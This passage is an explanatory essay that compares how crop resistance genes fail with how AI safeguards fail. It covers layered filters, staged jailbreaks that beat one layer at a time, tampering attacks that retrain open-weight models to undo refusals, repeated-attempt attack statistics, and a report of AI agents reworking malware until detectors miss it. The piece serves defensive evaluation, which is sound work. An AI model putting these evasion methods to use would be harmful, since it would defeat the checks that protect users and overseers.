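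DNA testing can help breeders find partial resistance that major genes hide. The genomic selection study simulated wheat breeding with genetic data from 1,628 real lines, to which it assigned invented resistance genes, two major ones and 80 with smaller effects. The simulated breeder predicted each plant's resistance from its DNA, using a statistical model fitted to plants whose resistance was already known. Fitting the model to plants without the major genes was crucial for long-term improvement in partial resistance. Breeders can then use the model to look for good partial resistance in plants that still have the major genes.

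### Can a strong filter hide a weak model?

A developer who judges each new model by how well the finished product resists attack has much the same problem as the wheat breeder. If the product's filters block nearly every attack, a model that would refuse dangerous requests scores about the same as one that would answer them.

McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026), in *STACK*, measured how large this difference can be. They put a small open model behind two filters, one for requests and one for answers. An attack that rephrases requests persuasively never produced a harmful answer on their most dangerous set of requests. With the filters off, it worked on more than 70% of them. Testing only the complete system would not have revealed how vulnerable the model was to this attack. The filters also blocked 15% of a set of harmless requests, which is more than most companies could accept.

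That is the first, well-supported kind of Vertifolia effect. SecureBio found something closer to the second kind when it tested an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra. The model had lost some of its predecessor's resistance, while the filter protecting it kept working. The tests don't show that the filter caused the loss, which could have come from any change in training.

To notice such a loss, a developer has to run the same attacks on the model without its filters at every release. Suppose the success rate against the complete system stays at 1% over three releases, while the rate against the unfiltered model rises from 10% to 30% and then 60%. Users are no worse off yet, but if somebody then finds a way past the filters, it will work on six times as many requests as it would have two releases earlier.

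We would need a further comparison to find out whether the filters were to blame. Companies often have strong classifiers for biological weapons and weaker ones, or none, for other harms. If models without their filters lost resistance mainly on the subjects with strong classifiers, that would suggest developers had stopped selecting for resistance there. Outsiders can't make either comparison on a closed model unless the company gives them a version without filters, as OpenAI did for SecureBio.

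### Thirty tries or a thousand

Layered defences in AI have the same appeal as gene pyramids. If a system has three independent layers and each lets through 10% of attacks, only 0.1% of attacks (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) get through all three. An attacker would need about 1,000 tries on average.

But suppose that the attacker can tell which layer blocked an attempt, and that a trick that works on one layer still works when combined with tricks for the others. The attacker can then spend about ten tries on the first layer, ten on the second and ten on the third:

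| Layers | Average tries if one attempt must beat all of them by luck | Average tries if the attacker can defeat them separately |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 100 | 20 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 30 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 40 |

An extra layer multiplies the work in the middle column by ten but adds only ten tries in the last column. The same difference exists between a fungus that has to overcome two resistance genes at once and one that can first adapt to a variety with gene A alone.

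McKenzie and colleagues found that an attack that dealt with the layers in stages succeeded on 71% of the dangerous requests, against the system that had stopped the persuasion attack completely. They suggest several ways to make staged attacks harder:

- **Make all refusals look alike.** A user should not be able to tell whether a filter or the model itself turned down the request.
- **Hide differences in timing.** A blocked request should still run through the remaining layers, so that a quick refusal doesn't give away which layer was responsible.
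- **Keep the filters private.** Developers should not release them, or close relatives of them, as open models or as separate moderation services.
- **Make the filters unusual.** A filter built from an unreleased model or trained on private data will have less in common with anything an attacker can practise on.

The first two hide the information that lets an attacker work on one layer at a time. They would also make it harder for honest users to learn why a system had refused them and whether to complain. The third is the AI version of not growing crop varieties that carry only one of a pyramid's genes. By the same reasoning, a company should be wary of using one of its filters as the only protection on a cheaper product, because attackers could learn to defeat it there.

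Even if an attacker can't separate the layers, the layers may all miss the same attacks. Suppose 2% of attacks use a disguise that gets past all three layers, and each layer misses about 8% of the rest. Each layer tested alone still lets through 10%. Together they let through just over 2%, instead of the 0.1% expected if their misses were independent, so an attacker needs about 50 tries on average rather than 1,000. A fourth layer of the same kind would hardly help.

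Designers sometimes have to choose between making filters independent and making them accurate. McKenzie and colleagues had their answer filter read only the answer, because a filter that also reads the request is exposed to the text that fooled the request filter. Anthropic's newer classifiers instead read the request and answer together to catch disguised answers. Which concern matters more depends on the attacks a system faces.

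Some defences look layered but don't work as a pyramid. In Anthropic's successor system, the compute-heavy classifier runs only on what the lighter check of activations sends to it. An attack that evades the first check therefore skips the classifier and has only the model's own training left to overcome.

Repairs also help less when an attacker can defeat a system one layer at a time. If a jailbreak combines three tricks and the developer fixes only the first layer, the other two tricks still work, and the attacker needs about ten more tries. If the developer replaced all three layers together, the attacker would need 30. Crop breeders lose even more when a pyramid of resistance genes fails, because they can't retrain the old genes.

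Layers also have ongoing side effects, which can add up. If three independent filters each block 0.5% of harmless requests, and any one of them can block a request, together they block almost 1.5%. Yield losses from resistance genes can add up in a similar way. Burdon and colleagues describe a study of eight sources of stem rust resistance in wheat, in which five had no clear effect on yield, while *Sr24* lowered it by 3% and *Sr26* by 9%. Breeders can sometimes make up for these losses by selecting the best lines. The Australian variety Kite carried *Sr26* and was among the highest-yielding wheats in New South Wales in the 1970s, and a later variety derived from it, Sunelg, carries both *Sr24* and *Sr26*.

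### Mixed fields

A farmer can sow a mixture of varieties with different resistance genes instead of putting several genes in one plant. Spores that can infect only one variety then fail when they land on the others. If each lesion leads to ten new ones in a uniform field, it leads to about 2.5 in an equal mixture of four varieties. After five cycles, one lesion has led to 100,000 in the uniform field and about 100 in the mixture.

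This assumes that spores land at random. The real benefit is smaller because many spores fall back on the plant they came from, which they can already infect.

In a large trial in Yunnan, China, in the late 1990s, farmers planted rice that was susceptible to blast between rows of resistant rice. The susceptible plants had far less disease than those grown alone. But the trial covered only two seasons, so it is better evidence that mixtures reduce disease than that they make resistance last. The REX Consortium makes the same criticism of most comparisons of these strategies.

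In theory, pyramids should last longer than mixtures. In a mixture of four single-gene varieties, a strain that overcomes two of the genes can infect twice as many plants as a strain that overcomes one. Overcoming the third and fourth genes lets it infect still more, which could eventually produce what plant pathologists call a super-race, able to infect everything in the field. If every plant in a region has all four genes, a strain gains nothing by overcoming only three. A mixture can still last if each new ability makes the fungus less successful on the other plants.

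*Models of Plant Resistance Deployment* (Rimbaud, Fabre and colleagues, 2021) reviews 69 modelling studies and warns that reducing disease and making resistance genes last don't necessarily go together. Farmers could preserve a resistance gene for decades by hardly using it, but most of their crop would then be unprotected. Researchers rely on models because they can rarely run experiments over whole landscapes, but the models' assumptions differ so much that their results are hard to compare directly.

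### One jailbreak, many models

AI services today are more like a wheat field planted with a single variety than one planted with a mixture. Many companies build products on the same few models with little modification, so a jailbreak for the underlying model may work on all of those products. Modest changes to the model or its setup don't reliably prevent this. In *Locking it down*, a report from the security company Sophos, Vörös started with 300 jailbreaks that worked on Llama-2-7B-Chat. Roughly 40–60% still worked after ordinary further training or with a different system prompt.

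Vörös then varied the model on purpose. The method, called salting, borrows an idea from password security, where systems add different random text to each password before scrambling it so that a thief can't crack them all with one precomputed table. Salting an AI model means retraining it so that it still refuses harmful requests, but with a different pattern of internal activity. The share of old jailbreaks that worked fell from 100% to 2.75% on Llama-2 and to 1.35% on another small model, Vicuna. Neither model did noticeably worse on a general knowledge exam.

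Vörös tested whether old jailbreaks still worked on the salted models, not how long it would take to find new ones. It may be no harder to find new jailbreaks for a salted model, just as salting a password doesn't make that one password harder to guess. The jailbreaks were all strings that the GCG algorithm had optimised for one model's internal calculations, which may make them unusually easy to disrupt. A jailbreak that a person writes in ordinary language may survive much larger changes, as the public DeepSeek jailbreak survived the move to a new model.

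Attacks can also carry over between systems from different developers. McKenzie and colleagues developed one on a stand-in that used Qwen filters, then tried it on a system with filters based on Google's Gemma. It succeeded on 33% of the dangerous requests, less than half the rate of the attack they developed on the Gemma system itself. They used some access to the Gemma filters to choose the most promising candidates, so an attacker without any might do worse.

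Variety probably slows the spread of a jailbreak, and it could make mass misuse take much more work. If an expert needed seven hours to jailbreak each of 1,000 varied systems, and no work carried over from one to the next, jailbreaking all of them would take 7,000 hours, or more than three years of full-time work, compared with seven hours if the systems were identical.

Someone who wants one dangerous answer, though, needs to jailbreak only one of those systems and can choose the weakest. If ten companies offer equally capable models and an attacker has an independent 10% chance of jailbreaking each, the attacker has about a 65% chance of jailbreaking at least one. Crop mixtures, by contrast, work in large part because a spore can't control where it lands.

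A company could keep attackers from choosing which version of a model to attack by assigning different versions to different accounts without saying which is which. Attackers could still open many accounts, but a jailbreak shared online would fail for most people who tried it. The company would have to run its safety tests on every version, because an average score could hide one that was easy to break.

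## How can durability be tested before attackers test it?

An average can also hide a kind of attack that always succeeds against one version. Plant pathologists have long looked for such gaps in crop varieties, and some of their methods apply to AI with little change.

### How breeders look for gaps

Pathologists identify a race by exposing a standard set of plant lines, called a differential set, to one sample of the fungus. A breeder can also do the reverse and expose a new variety to many known races.

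Either test needs a control. *Virulence of Hungarian Plasmopara halstedii Isolates on Sunflower Differential Lines* describes tests with samples of sunflower downy mildew from the past five years. Every sample infected Iregi, a susceptible variety, so the researchers knew that the mildew was alive and that their infection method worked. If a sample failed to infect another line, that line's resistance was the likely reason. AI testers need to try their attacks on an undefended model for the same purpose. Nasr and colleagues' static attacks never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without an added defence, so tests with those attacks could not have shown whether a defence helped.

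Comparing closely related plants with and without a particular gene can show whether that gene has stopped working. *Breakdown of resistance to grapevine downy mildew upon limited deployment* tested a mildew strain suspected of overcoming *Rpv3*, a stretch of DNA that protects the grape variety Bianca. The researchers took six offspring of Bianca and Chardonnay, three with *Rpv3* and three without, and infected them with the suspect strain and two others. The plants with *Rpv3* reacted to the two other strains with spots of dead tissue but did not react to the suspect strain. The equivalent test for AI is to attack the same model with and without one patch.

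Greenhouse tests cover only strains that somebody has already collected, so breeders also need field trials in many places. AHDB based its August 2025 yellow rust ratings on 33 trials, 28 with natural infection and five that staff infected on purpose. It normally includes older results with less weight, but after *Yr15* failed it used only results from 2025. It had last excluded older results in 2016, after another big change in the fungus. The 2025 ratings may still be too high for some varieties, because a wheat that depended on *Yr15* would have looked healthy in trials the new strain had not reached.

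Pathologists also run surveys to catch new races early. In 2026, the Global Rust Reference Center and its partners monitored small "sentinel" plots of selected wheat lines at 77 sites across Europe. That February and March, the centre tested more than 120 varieties from seven countries against eight races. The centre's *Wheat vulnerability to yellow rust* reports large differences across Europe in how much wheat depended on *Yr15*. The centre could respond quickly because researchers had prepared for such testing two to three years earlier.

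A survey can easily miss a new race while it is rare. Niab warns that unusual races often turn up in only one sample from one place. If a race made up 1% of the fungus, 24 random samples would have about a 21% chance of including it, and reaching a 95% chance would take about 300 samples.

The same arithmetic limits what a long run of good results can prove. If a tester tries *n* random strains and none overcomes a resistance gene, she can be 95% confident only that the share of strains that can overcome it is below about 3/*n*. *Yr15* had worked against strains from a collection of more than 3,000. Even if that had been a perfect random sample with no failures, one strain in 1,000 could still have overcome the gene. Likewise, 3,000 failed jailbreak attempts don't rule out a method that works once in 1,000 tries, and they are even weaker evidence about methods that nobody tried.

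### Finding a narrow defence in a table

Van der Plank's test, which looks for an interaction between variety and race, can also reveal a narrow defence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer tries three families of attack on a model with no defence and with each of two defences. The table gives the percentage of attempts that work:

| | Family 1 | Family 2 | Family 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
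| Undefended | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Defence A | 2 | 2 | 80 | 28 |
| Defence B | 28 | 28 | 28 | 28 |
| Mean | 36.7 | 36.7 | 62.7 | 45.3 |

A and B have the same average. To separate them, the developer calculates a residual for each cell:

residual = success rate − row mean − column mean + overall mean

For defence A and family 3, this is 80 − 28 − 62.7 + 45.3, or about 34.7. The full set is:

| | Family 1 | Family 2 | Family 3 |
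|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 8.7 | 8.7 | −17.3 |
| Defence A | −17.3 | −17.3 | 34.7 |
| Defence B | 8.7 | 8.7 | −17.3 |

The largest residual marks the family that A doesn't stop.

The residuals in the other two rows can be misleading. B works equally well against all three families, but its residuals are not zero because A's uneven results shift the column means. This could make B look weak against families 1 and 2. Jenns, Leonard and Moll (1982), in *Stability analyses for estimating relative durability of quantitative resistance*, studied one way to avoid this problem, which is to judge each strain's strength by the disease it causes on the variety with the least race-specific resistance. In simulated data, this was about as accurate overall as using the average across varieties, and it seemed better when few genes were involved.

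For AI, the natural baseline is the undefended model. Compared with it, A lowers the success rate by 78, 78 and 0 percentage points across the three attacks, while B lowers it by 52 points for each, so only A's benefit depends on the attack.

That makes B broader, but hardly safe. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have about an 81% chance of getting past B within five tries. The interaction measures how evenly a defence works, so a developer still has to check the attack success rates.

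### What the table can miss

If the developer had never thought of family 3, the table would contain only 80s for the undefended model, 2s for A and 28s for B. Every residual would be zero. A would look perfectly broad and fourteen times better than B. The test can reveal a gap only if the table includes an attack that exploits it. Czech samples of barley mildew were falsely reassuring about *Mlp* in the same way.

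The choice of scale also affects whether a defence seems to interact with the type of attack. Suppose three attacks work 80%, 40% and 10% of the time on an undefended model, and a defence halves all three rates. The reductions are 40, 20 and 5 percentage points, which looks like an interaction even though the defence has the same proportional effect on each attack. Plant pathologists often avoid this problem by scoring disease on a scale where each step represents roughly twice as much disease as the last.

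Parlevliet (1977), in *Evidence of Differential Interaction in the Polygenic Hordeum vulgare-Puccinia hordei Relation*, used such a scale to test whether the partial resistance of barley to leaf rust was really horizontal. He exposed three partly resistant varieties to five strains of the fungus, in field plots separated by oilseed rape. These were the percentages of leaf area affected:

| Variety | Strain 11-1 | Strain 18 | Strain 1-2 | Strain 22 | Strain 24 |
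|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berac | 8.1 | 6.7 | 3.1 | 5.0 | 0.9 |
| Julia | 4.5 | 12.1 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| Vada | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.22 | 0.06 |

Without any interaction, strain 18 should have affected only about 2.9% of Julia's leaf area. But across the whole table, experimental error could explain the interaction. It became clear only when Parlevliet used a more precise measure in the greenhouse, the number of days from infection until new spores appeared.

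Resistance can therefore look horizontal because the experiment is too crude. Parlevliet and a colleague had already found a deeper problem by modeling plants with five minor resistance genes and a fungus with five matching genes. Every gene in the model was specific, but together their effects looked almost like one broad effect, because most of the variation in disease came from overall differences between varieties and between strains.

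An AI model with fifty separate patches could give the same impression. If each family of attacks used both patched and unpatched tricks, the success rates would look moderate and similar across families. Attackers could then drop the patched tricks and keep the rest.

Small interactions also take many attempts to detect. With 50 attempts per cell and a true success rate of 28%, chance would typically move the measured rate by about 6 percentage points. Reducing that to 1 point would take about 2,000 attempts per cell.

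### Stronger tests for AI systems

A developer can improve on a fixed list of known attacks by leaving some attack families out of training and using them only for testing. These families have to be substantially different from the ones used in training. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, built a large version of the variety-by-race table, with 65 models as rows and 11 attacks as columns. Three patterns explained 89% of the variation in attack success, and attacks with similar algorithms tended to succeed on the same models. Eleven attacks may therefore provide little more information than three well-chosen ones, and holding out one attack is a weak test if the training includes its close relatives.

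Secrecy makes a held-out test more convincing. Che and colleagues also used attacks from the UK's AI Security Institute that only the co-authors who worked there could access, so those responsible for the defences could not have prepared for these attacks, even by accident.

Testing with attacks that appeared after training ended gives stronger evidence, because nobody could have trained on them or chosen the defence with them in mind. The resistance gene *Yr15* faced this kind of test when a new strain overcame it in 2025. Piet and colleagues' ten months of dated conversations allow a similar test of jailbreak detectors. The developer should check that the later attacks aren't old ones reworded, and keep in mind that most targeted some other system.

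An adaptive attacker targets the defence itself, so the result depends heavily on the attacker's resources. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, recommend making claims about safeguards as specific as the ratings for safes. A TL-15 rating means that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. It doesn't cover longer attacks or explosives. A similar rating for a chatbot would specify the number of attempts, the amount of computing power and what the attacker could see.

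Skilled people can find approaches that an automated attacker never tries, so the hours they need are a better measure still. AISI's figures of 10 minutes and over 7 hours are easy to compare because both searches succeeded. If testers find nothing, their hours give only a lower limit on the time needed. Cunningham and colleagues' testers spent 1,736 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. If such jailbreaks came at random at a steady rate, this would mean, with 95% confidence, fewer than about one per 580 hours. But a steady rate is doubtful, because a hundred people who spend ten hours each may all try the same obvious ideas, while one person with 1,000 hours has time to get past them.

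Survival in use is the strongest evidence of durability, and Johnson's definition of durable resistance requires it, but it comes too late for a developer deciding whether to release a model. Time in use is evidence only when many people have the chance and a reason to attack, and AI companies replace their models so often that few versions build up a long record. A public contest to break the model before release is a reasonable compromise, provided the prizes are large enough to attract serious attackers. Breeders have tried to predict durability from how much fitness a pathogen loses when it evolves to escape resistance, but *Xa7*'s mixed record suggests that such predictions can't replace years in the field.

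These tests don't always rank in this order, because an adaptive attacker with a small budget can do worse than a good fixed list, as happened with one of Shah and colleagues' models.

### When attackers can change the model

People who download an open-weight model can tamper with it by retraining it or altering its internal activations. Developers can't patch those copies, so testing before release matters even more. Yet *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no sign in public documents that leading open-weight developers rigorously tested their models against tampering.

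In December 2024, Qi and colleagues showed how easily such tests can mislead by re-examining two defences that were supposed to survive retraining. RepNoise tries to turn a model's internal representation of harmful material into random noise. Its developers had reported that a protected model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after retraining on up to 10,000 harmful examples. TAR suppresses dangerous knowledge and then trains the model to resist attempts to restore it. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) described TAR as the first method to withstand its developers' rigorous testing, which covered 28 attacks and up to 5,000 steps of retraining.

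Qi and colleagues mostly kept to the attacks that the defences' developers had considered, and changed small details:

| Defence | Change to the test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RepNoise | Five runs with the training examples in random order | At two of three settings, the worst run was about as harmful as the unprotected model |
| TAR | Five random runs of three attacks | Every attack reached over 60% on a test of hazardous biology, where the original paper had reported two failures and one partial success of about 45% |
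| TAR | A gentler start to the retraining | The attack succeeded much more consistently |
| TAR, first version | Ordinary chat formatting, with the whole answer scored | Accuracy rose from about 25%, the level of guessing, to over 45% without any retraining |

RepNoise's original test used the same order of examples every time, so repeating it would always have given the same reassuring result. An attacker can repeat the retraining with different orders and keep the best result.

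Qi and colleagues also investigated why TAR had seemed to work. Some attacks began with very large changes to the model, which probably damaged it. Starting the retraining more gently avoided most of that damage. TAR seems to have resisted retraining partly by making it unstable, and this weakness became easier to find once the researchers understood how the defence worked.

Neither RepNoise nor TAR had removed the harmful information. Retraining a RepNoise model on just 100 harmless examples largely brought back its harmful answers. A TAR model largely recovered its score on hazardous biology after retraining on text that TAR was not meant to suppress.

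TAR's developers had found one of its weak points themselves. A common form of retraining that needs little compute largely broke the defence, but it accounted for only two of their 28 attacks, while 20 were variations on ordinary retraining with a single dataset. Their main table reported the average. If 26 attacks left accuracy at 25% and two raised it to 65%, the average would be 28%. Breeders would make the same mistake if they tested a variety against 26 samples of one pathogen race and two of another, then reported the mean.

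Che and colleagues compared eight methods of removing dangerous biology knowledge from one small model, Llama 3 8B. They used five attacks that changed only the prompt and six that tampered with the model. This table shows accuracy on hazardous biology questions for some of the methods, where guessing would score about 25%:

| Method | Before attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Conversation score out of 10 |
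|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| Circuit Breakers | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% | 7.1 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |

Circuit Breakers looked almost perfect against prompts alone, but at most 16 steps of retraining on no more than 128 examples restored nearly all the harmful behavior it had suppressed. TAR held up best against this tampering, but the model it produced could barely hold a conversation. A breeder would likewise reject a wheat that resisted rust by hardly growing.

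Tampering tests may also help developers whose models stay on their own servers. Engineers design buildings to carry several times the expected load, and Che and colleagues suggest a similar safety margin for AI models. The better of two retraining attacks recovered at least as much knowledge as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models, and it matched or beat the AI Security Institute's secret attacks on 60. A developer who can't anticipate every prompt could therefore use retraining to get a pessimistic estimate of what prompts might achieve.

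That estimate could be far too pessimistic. For Circuit Breakers, tampering recovered 40 percentage points, while the five prompt attacks recovered only two. But Circuit Breakers later failed completely against Nasr and colleagues' stronger prompt attacks. In that case the estimate was closer to the truth, although the tasks were different.

In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried to make such tests harder for weak defences to pass. They ran nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, five of which had added defences. For each pairing of model and attack, software tried 40 combinations of settings and kept the most harmful result. An automated judge scored each model from 0 to 1 on how willingly, specifically and convincingly it answered harmful requests.

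An attack counted only if the model lost no more than 10% of its score on a general exam. Without this rule, a model whose abilities have been ruined can look dangerous because it no longer refuses anything. One model's exam score fell from 59% to 18% when the search for attacks did not account for lost ability.

Every model, including those with added defences, reached a harmfulness score above 0.74. TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12, but its exam score before any attack was about 18%, compared with 45% for the unprotected model. Part of that gap came from answers in the wrong format. Most of the models were small, though brief tests on two larger ones gave similar results.

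A defence tested only against a weak attack can appear to work even if it fails against a stronger one. Hossain and colleagues tuned a defence called Booster against a weak attack, with at most 64 steps of retraining and 2% harmful examples. On one model, it cut the harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full attack, every version they tried still scored at least 0.82.

The number of retraining steps a model withstands can make it seem more durable than it is. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that the 10,000 steps that O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models withstood cost about $200. Larger models would cost more to retrain, but the author knew of no rigorous study of how much harder they would be to attack.

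Some attackers don't need to retrain the model. *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning* reports that two simple attacks raised success rates against recent defences from under 10% to between 16% and 97%. One was the familiar trick of supplying the beginning of the model's answer. These defences had a gap much like defence A's in the invented table, and their developers had not tested the column that would have revealed it. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that testing only against harmful retraining gives an incomplete picture of tamper resistance.

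*TamperTest* measures defences throughout retraining instead of only before and after. Two defences that both fail by the end can look identical in a before-and-after test, even if one failed almost at once and the other took thousands of steps to do so.

### What a durability claim should state

A claim that a safeguard is durable means little without the conditions of the test. At a minimum, it should state:

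- which version of the system the testers attacked, and when
- which attack families they used, and which of those the developer had trained against
- what the attackers could see and change
- how many attempts, retraining steps, expert hours or dollars they had
- the worst result as well as the average, and how many times they repeated each attack
- how often the same attacks worked without the defence
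- how much ability the model lost, both from the defence and from the successful attacks
- how many harmless requests the defence blocked

Here is an invented example: "In March, eight experts spent 400 hours attacking version 3 through the public chat service. They used five attack families, two of which the developer had not trained against. One of those two was the most successful family, and it worked on 6% of forbidden requests, compared with 71% without the defence. The average success rate was 2%, and the experts ran each family three separate times. Successful attacks lowered the model's accuracy on science questions by 5%. The defence itself had no measurable effect on accuracy and blocked one harmless request in 1,000." A reader can tell from this that the defence was useful but weaker against unfamiliar attacks, and that nobody tested what would happen if the model's weights leaked.

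Someone also has to withdraw the claim when it stops being true. In early April 2025, AHDB told farmers to stop relying on its yellow rust ratings, weeks before it announced that *Yr15* had failed. It gave this warning even though it had no replacement ratings until August.

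## Where does the comparison with crops mislead?

When an AI developer announces that a safeguard has failed, it also tells attackers where to try, whereas AHDB could tell every wheat farmer in Britain to stop trusting its ratings without helping the fungus. This is one of several differences between crops and AI. Some make narrow patches more useful than the crop record suggests, while others make partial defences less useful.

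### Slowing an epidemic and preventing a single success

Partial resistance can protect a field because a plant disease has to keep spreading. Epidemiologists measure the spread with the basic reproduction number, R₀, the number of new infections one infection causes in a susceptible population. As *The Epidemiology of Plant Virus Disease* explains, an epidemic grows if R₀ is above 1 and shrinks if below.

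Suppose each infected plant infects three others, and a new variety cuts transmission by 70%. Each infected plant then infects 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 others on average. A hundred infected plants lead to 90 more, then 81, and the epidemic dies out after about 1,000 infections in total. Without the resistance, the disease would pass that total within two rounds. The variety stops the epidemic even though each infected plant still causes 30% as many infections as before.

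The threshold isn't completely reliable even in crops. *The Curse of Black Sigatoka* models a leaf disease of bananas in which some spores need mates, which are easier to find when a lot of leaf is already infected. In that model, an established epidemic can persist with R₀ below 1. *Quantitative Resistance Deployment Can Strengthen Epidemics in Perennial Plants* describes a model in which partial resistance mostly reduced damage at first, but long-run epidemics were sometimes worse than with no resistance.

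Jailbreaks have no such threshold, because someone who gets a dangerous answer doesn't need to pass it on. If each attempt has the same independent chance *p* of working, then after *n* attempts:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each jailbreak attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A defence that cuts the chance per attempt by 70%, the same proportion by which the resistant variety cut transmission, lowers this to 26%. But the attacker can get back to 63% by making about 3,300 attempts.

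How much this matters depends on the harm. The table compares the number of successes with the chance of getting at least one:

| Attempts | Average successes at 0.1% | Average successes at 0.03% | At least one success at 0.1% | At least one success at 0.03% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 10% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.3 | 63% | 26% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 3 | Over 99.9% | 95% |

A defence that blocks 70% of jailbreak attempts prevents 70% of the harm from petty scams, however many people try, because those harms add up. The same defence achieves very little against 10,000 attempts if one success is enough for a catastrophe. The crop record is therefore a fair guide to the value of partial defences against harms that add up, but it overstates their value against catastrophes that need only one success.

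Few harms need only one answer, though. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about AISI's testing, Davies (2025) explains that his team looks for universal jailbreaks because some harmful projects take many exchanges with a model. If a project needed ten answers and the attacker had to break through separately for each, it would take 10,000 attempts on average, with a 0.1% chance of success per attempt. With a universal jailbreak, the attacker has to break through only once, so the formula applies best to finding one.

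### When attempts are not independent

The formula usually overstates how much attackers gain by trying again. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried three attack methods on two older models, GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.1 8B, using 159 harmful requests. With 1,000 attempts per request, the attacks succeeded on 72% to 100% of them, depending on the method, the model and how the researchers judged the answers. Some requests were much harder to get answered than others.

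For example, suppose an attack works 2% of the time on half of all requests and never works on the other half. The average success rate is 1% per attempt, so the formula predicts success on 63% of requests within 100 attempts. The true figure is 43%, and it can't exceed 50% with any number of attempts.

Feng and colleagues describe the spread of difficulty with a Beta distribution, a flexible curve for probabilities. After a large number of attempts *N*, this gives:

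share of requests never answered ≈ *C* × *N*^(−α)

Here *C* is a constant, and α is smaller when more of the requests are very hard. If α is 0.4, making ten times as many attempts still leaves about 40% of the previously unanswered requests unanswered. Using only the first 100 attempts at each request, the researchers predicted the attack success rate after 1,000 to within 1.7 percentage points on average. A simpler method was off by 12 points because it took each request's success rate so far as its true rate, and so predicted that a request that had failed 100 times would never succeed.

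They also found that the best attack can change with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1 mini, randomly altering letters worked less often on the first try than adding text written by a specially trained model, but by 15 tries it was more likely to have succeeded.

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes the exact formula. In tests of five small models, after many attempts, the share of requests still unanswered fell faster than a fixed α would predict. In both accounts, the hardest requests determine what happens after thousands of attempts. Developers usually protect the most dangerous subjects best, so results from a general list of requests may exaggerate how quickly repeated attempts succeed on those subjects.

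Repeating an attack still helps against recent models. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that the success rate of prompt injection against GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 3.1% with one attempt to 20.0% within 15. For Claude Opus 5, it rose from 0.2% to 2.0%. If the attempts had been independent, the rates within 15 attempts would have been about 38% and 3%, respectively.

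More attempts also mean more chances for a judge to mistake a useless answer for a success. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) describes a test that repeated harmful requests without changing them. Every request counted as a success when answers were checked only for refusal phrases, but only 50% did when an AI model assessed the answers. The researchers' informal review put the figure at 42%, which is still high for an attack that only repeats requests.

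### Opponents who can read

People who write jailbreaks can read about a defence, work out why their last attempt failed and choose the next one accordingly, whereas mutations in rust arise regardless of whether they would overcome a new resistance gene. Jailbreakers can also teach each other. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking. They add that combinations of simple, public techniques produced tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models.

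AI can now do some of this adapting. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian espionage operation whose AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware, then modified and rebuilt any detected malware until the products no longer caught it. An attacker could also use this loop against any jailbreak filter that reveals what it has blocked.

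McDonald and Linde also point out that crop rotation and extreme weather can regularly kill most of a pathogen population, which removes some variants and slows adaptation. Jailbreaks shared online don't go through similar losses. For all these reasons, attackers may get past a narrow patch sooner than the history of resistance genes would suggest.

This also makes openness riskier. Pathologists can publish which genes a wheat variety carries and which races overcome them, and the fungus can't use the information. But Nasr and colleagues' attack search succeeded more often against the MELON defence when it had details of how MELON worked. A developer therefore has to weigh the value of outside scrutiny against the help that published details give attackers.

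People who find a jailbreak can choose to report it, as Amazon's researchers did, and sometimes they do so before anyone has misused it. Breeders, by contrast, usually learn about a new race of a pathogen from diseased plants.

### Quick repairs and closed accounts

Developers can retrain a defence every week and give it to every user of an online service at once, while breeders need years to replace one. A patch can therefore be useful even if it works for only a month, though a resistance gene that failed that quickly would be worthless. The comparison with crops thus makes narrow defences look less useful than they are, at least for models that stay on the developer's own servers.

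Developers can respond quickly only to jailbreaks they know about. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that companies can usually fix those, but that in August 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers that offered a concrete way to report them. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI, now SpaceXAI, a universal jailbreak with evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

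Even where a route exists, the confidentiality agreement may leave it unclear whether researchers can warn other companies with the same weakness. AI has nothing as established as Britain's national survey of cereal diseases, though a rough equivalent is beginning to appear. In July 2026, university researchers released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws to CERT/CC, which has coordinated the repair of software flaws since 1988.

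Developers can also watch for jailbreak attempts and close the accounts responsible, which has no close parallel in crops. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) examines 832 of the accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026.

Bans can matter a great deal when an attack needs many attempts. Suppose that each attempt has a 0.1% chance of working and a 1% chance of getting the account closed instead. The chance that the attacker succeeds before losing the account is:

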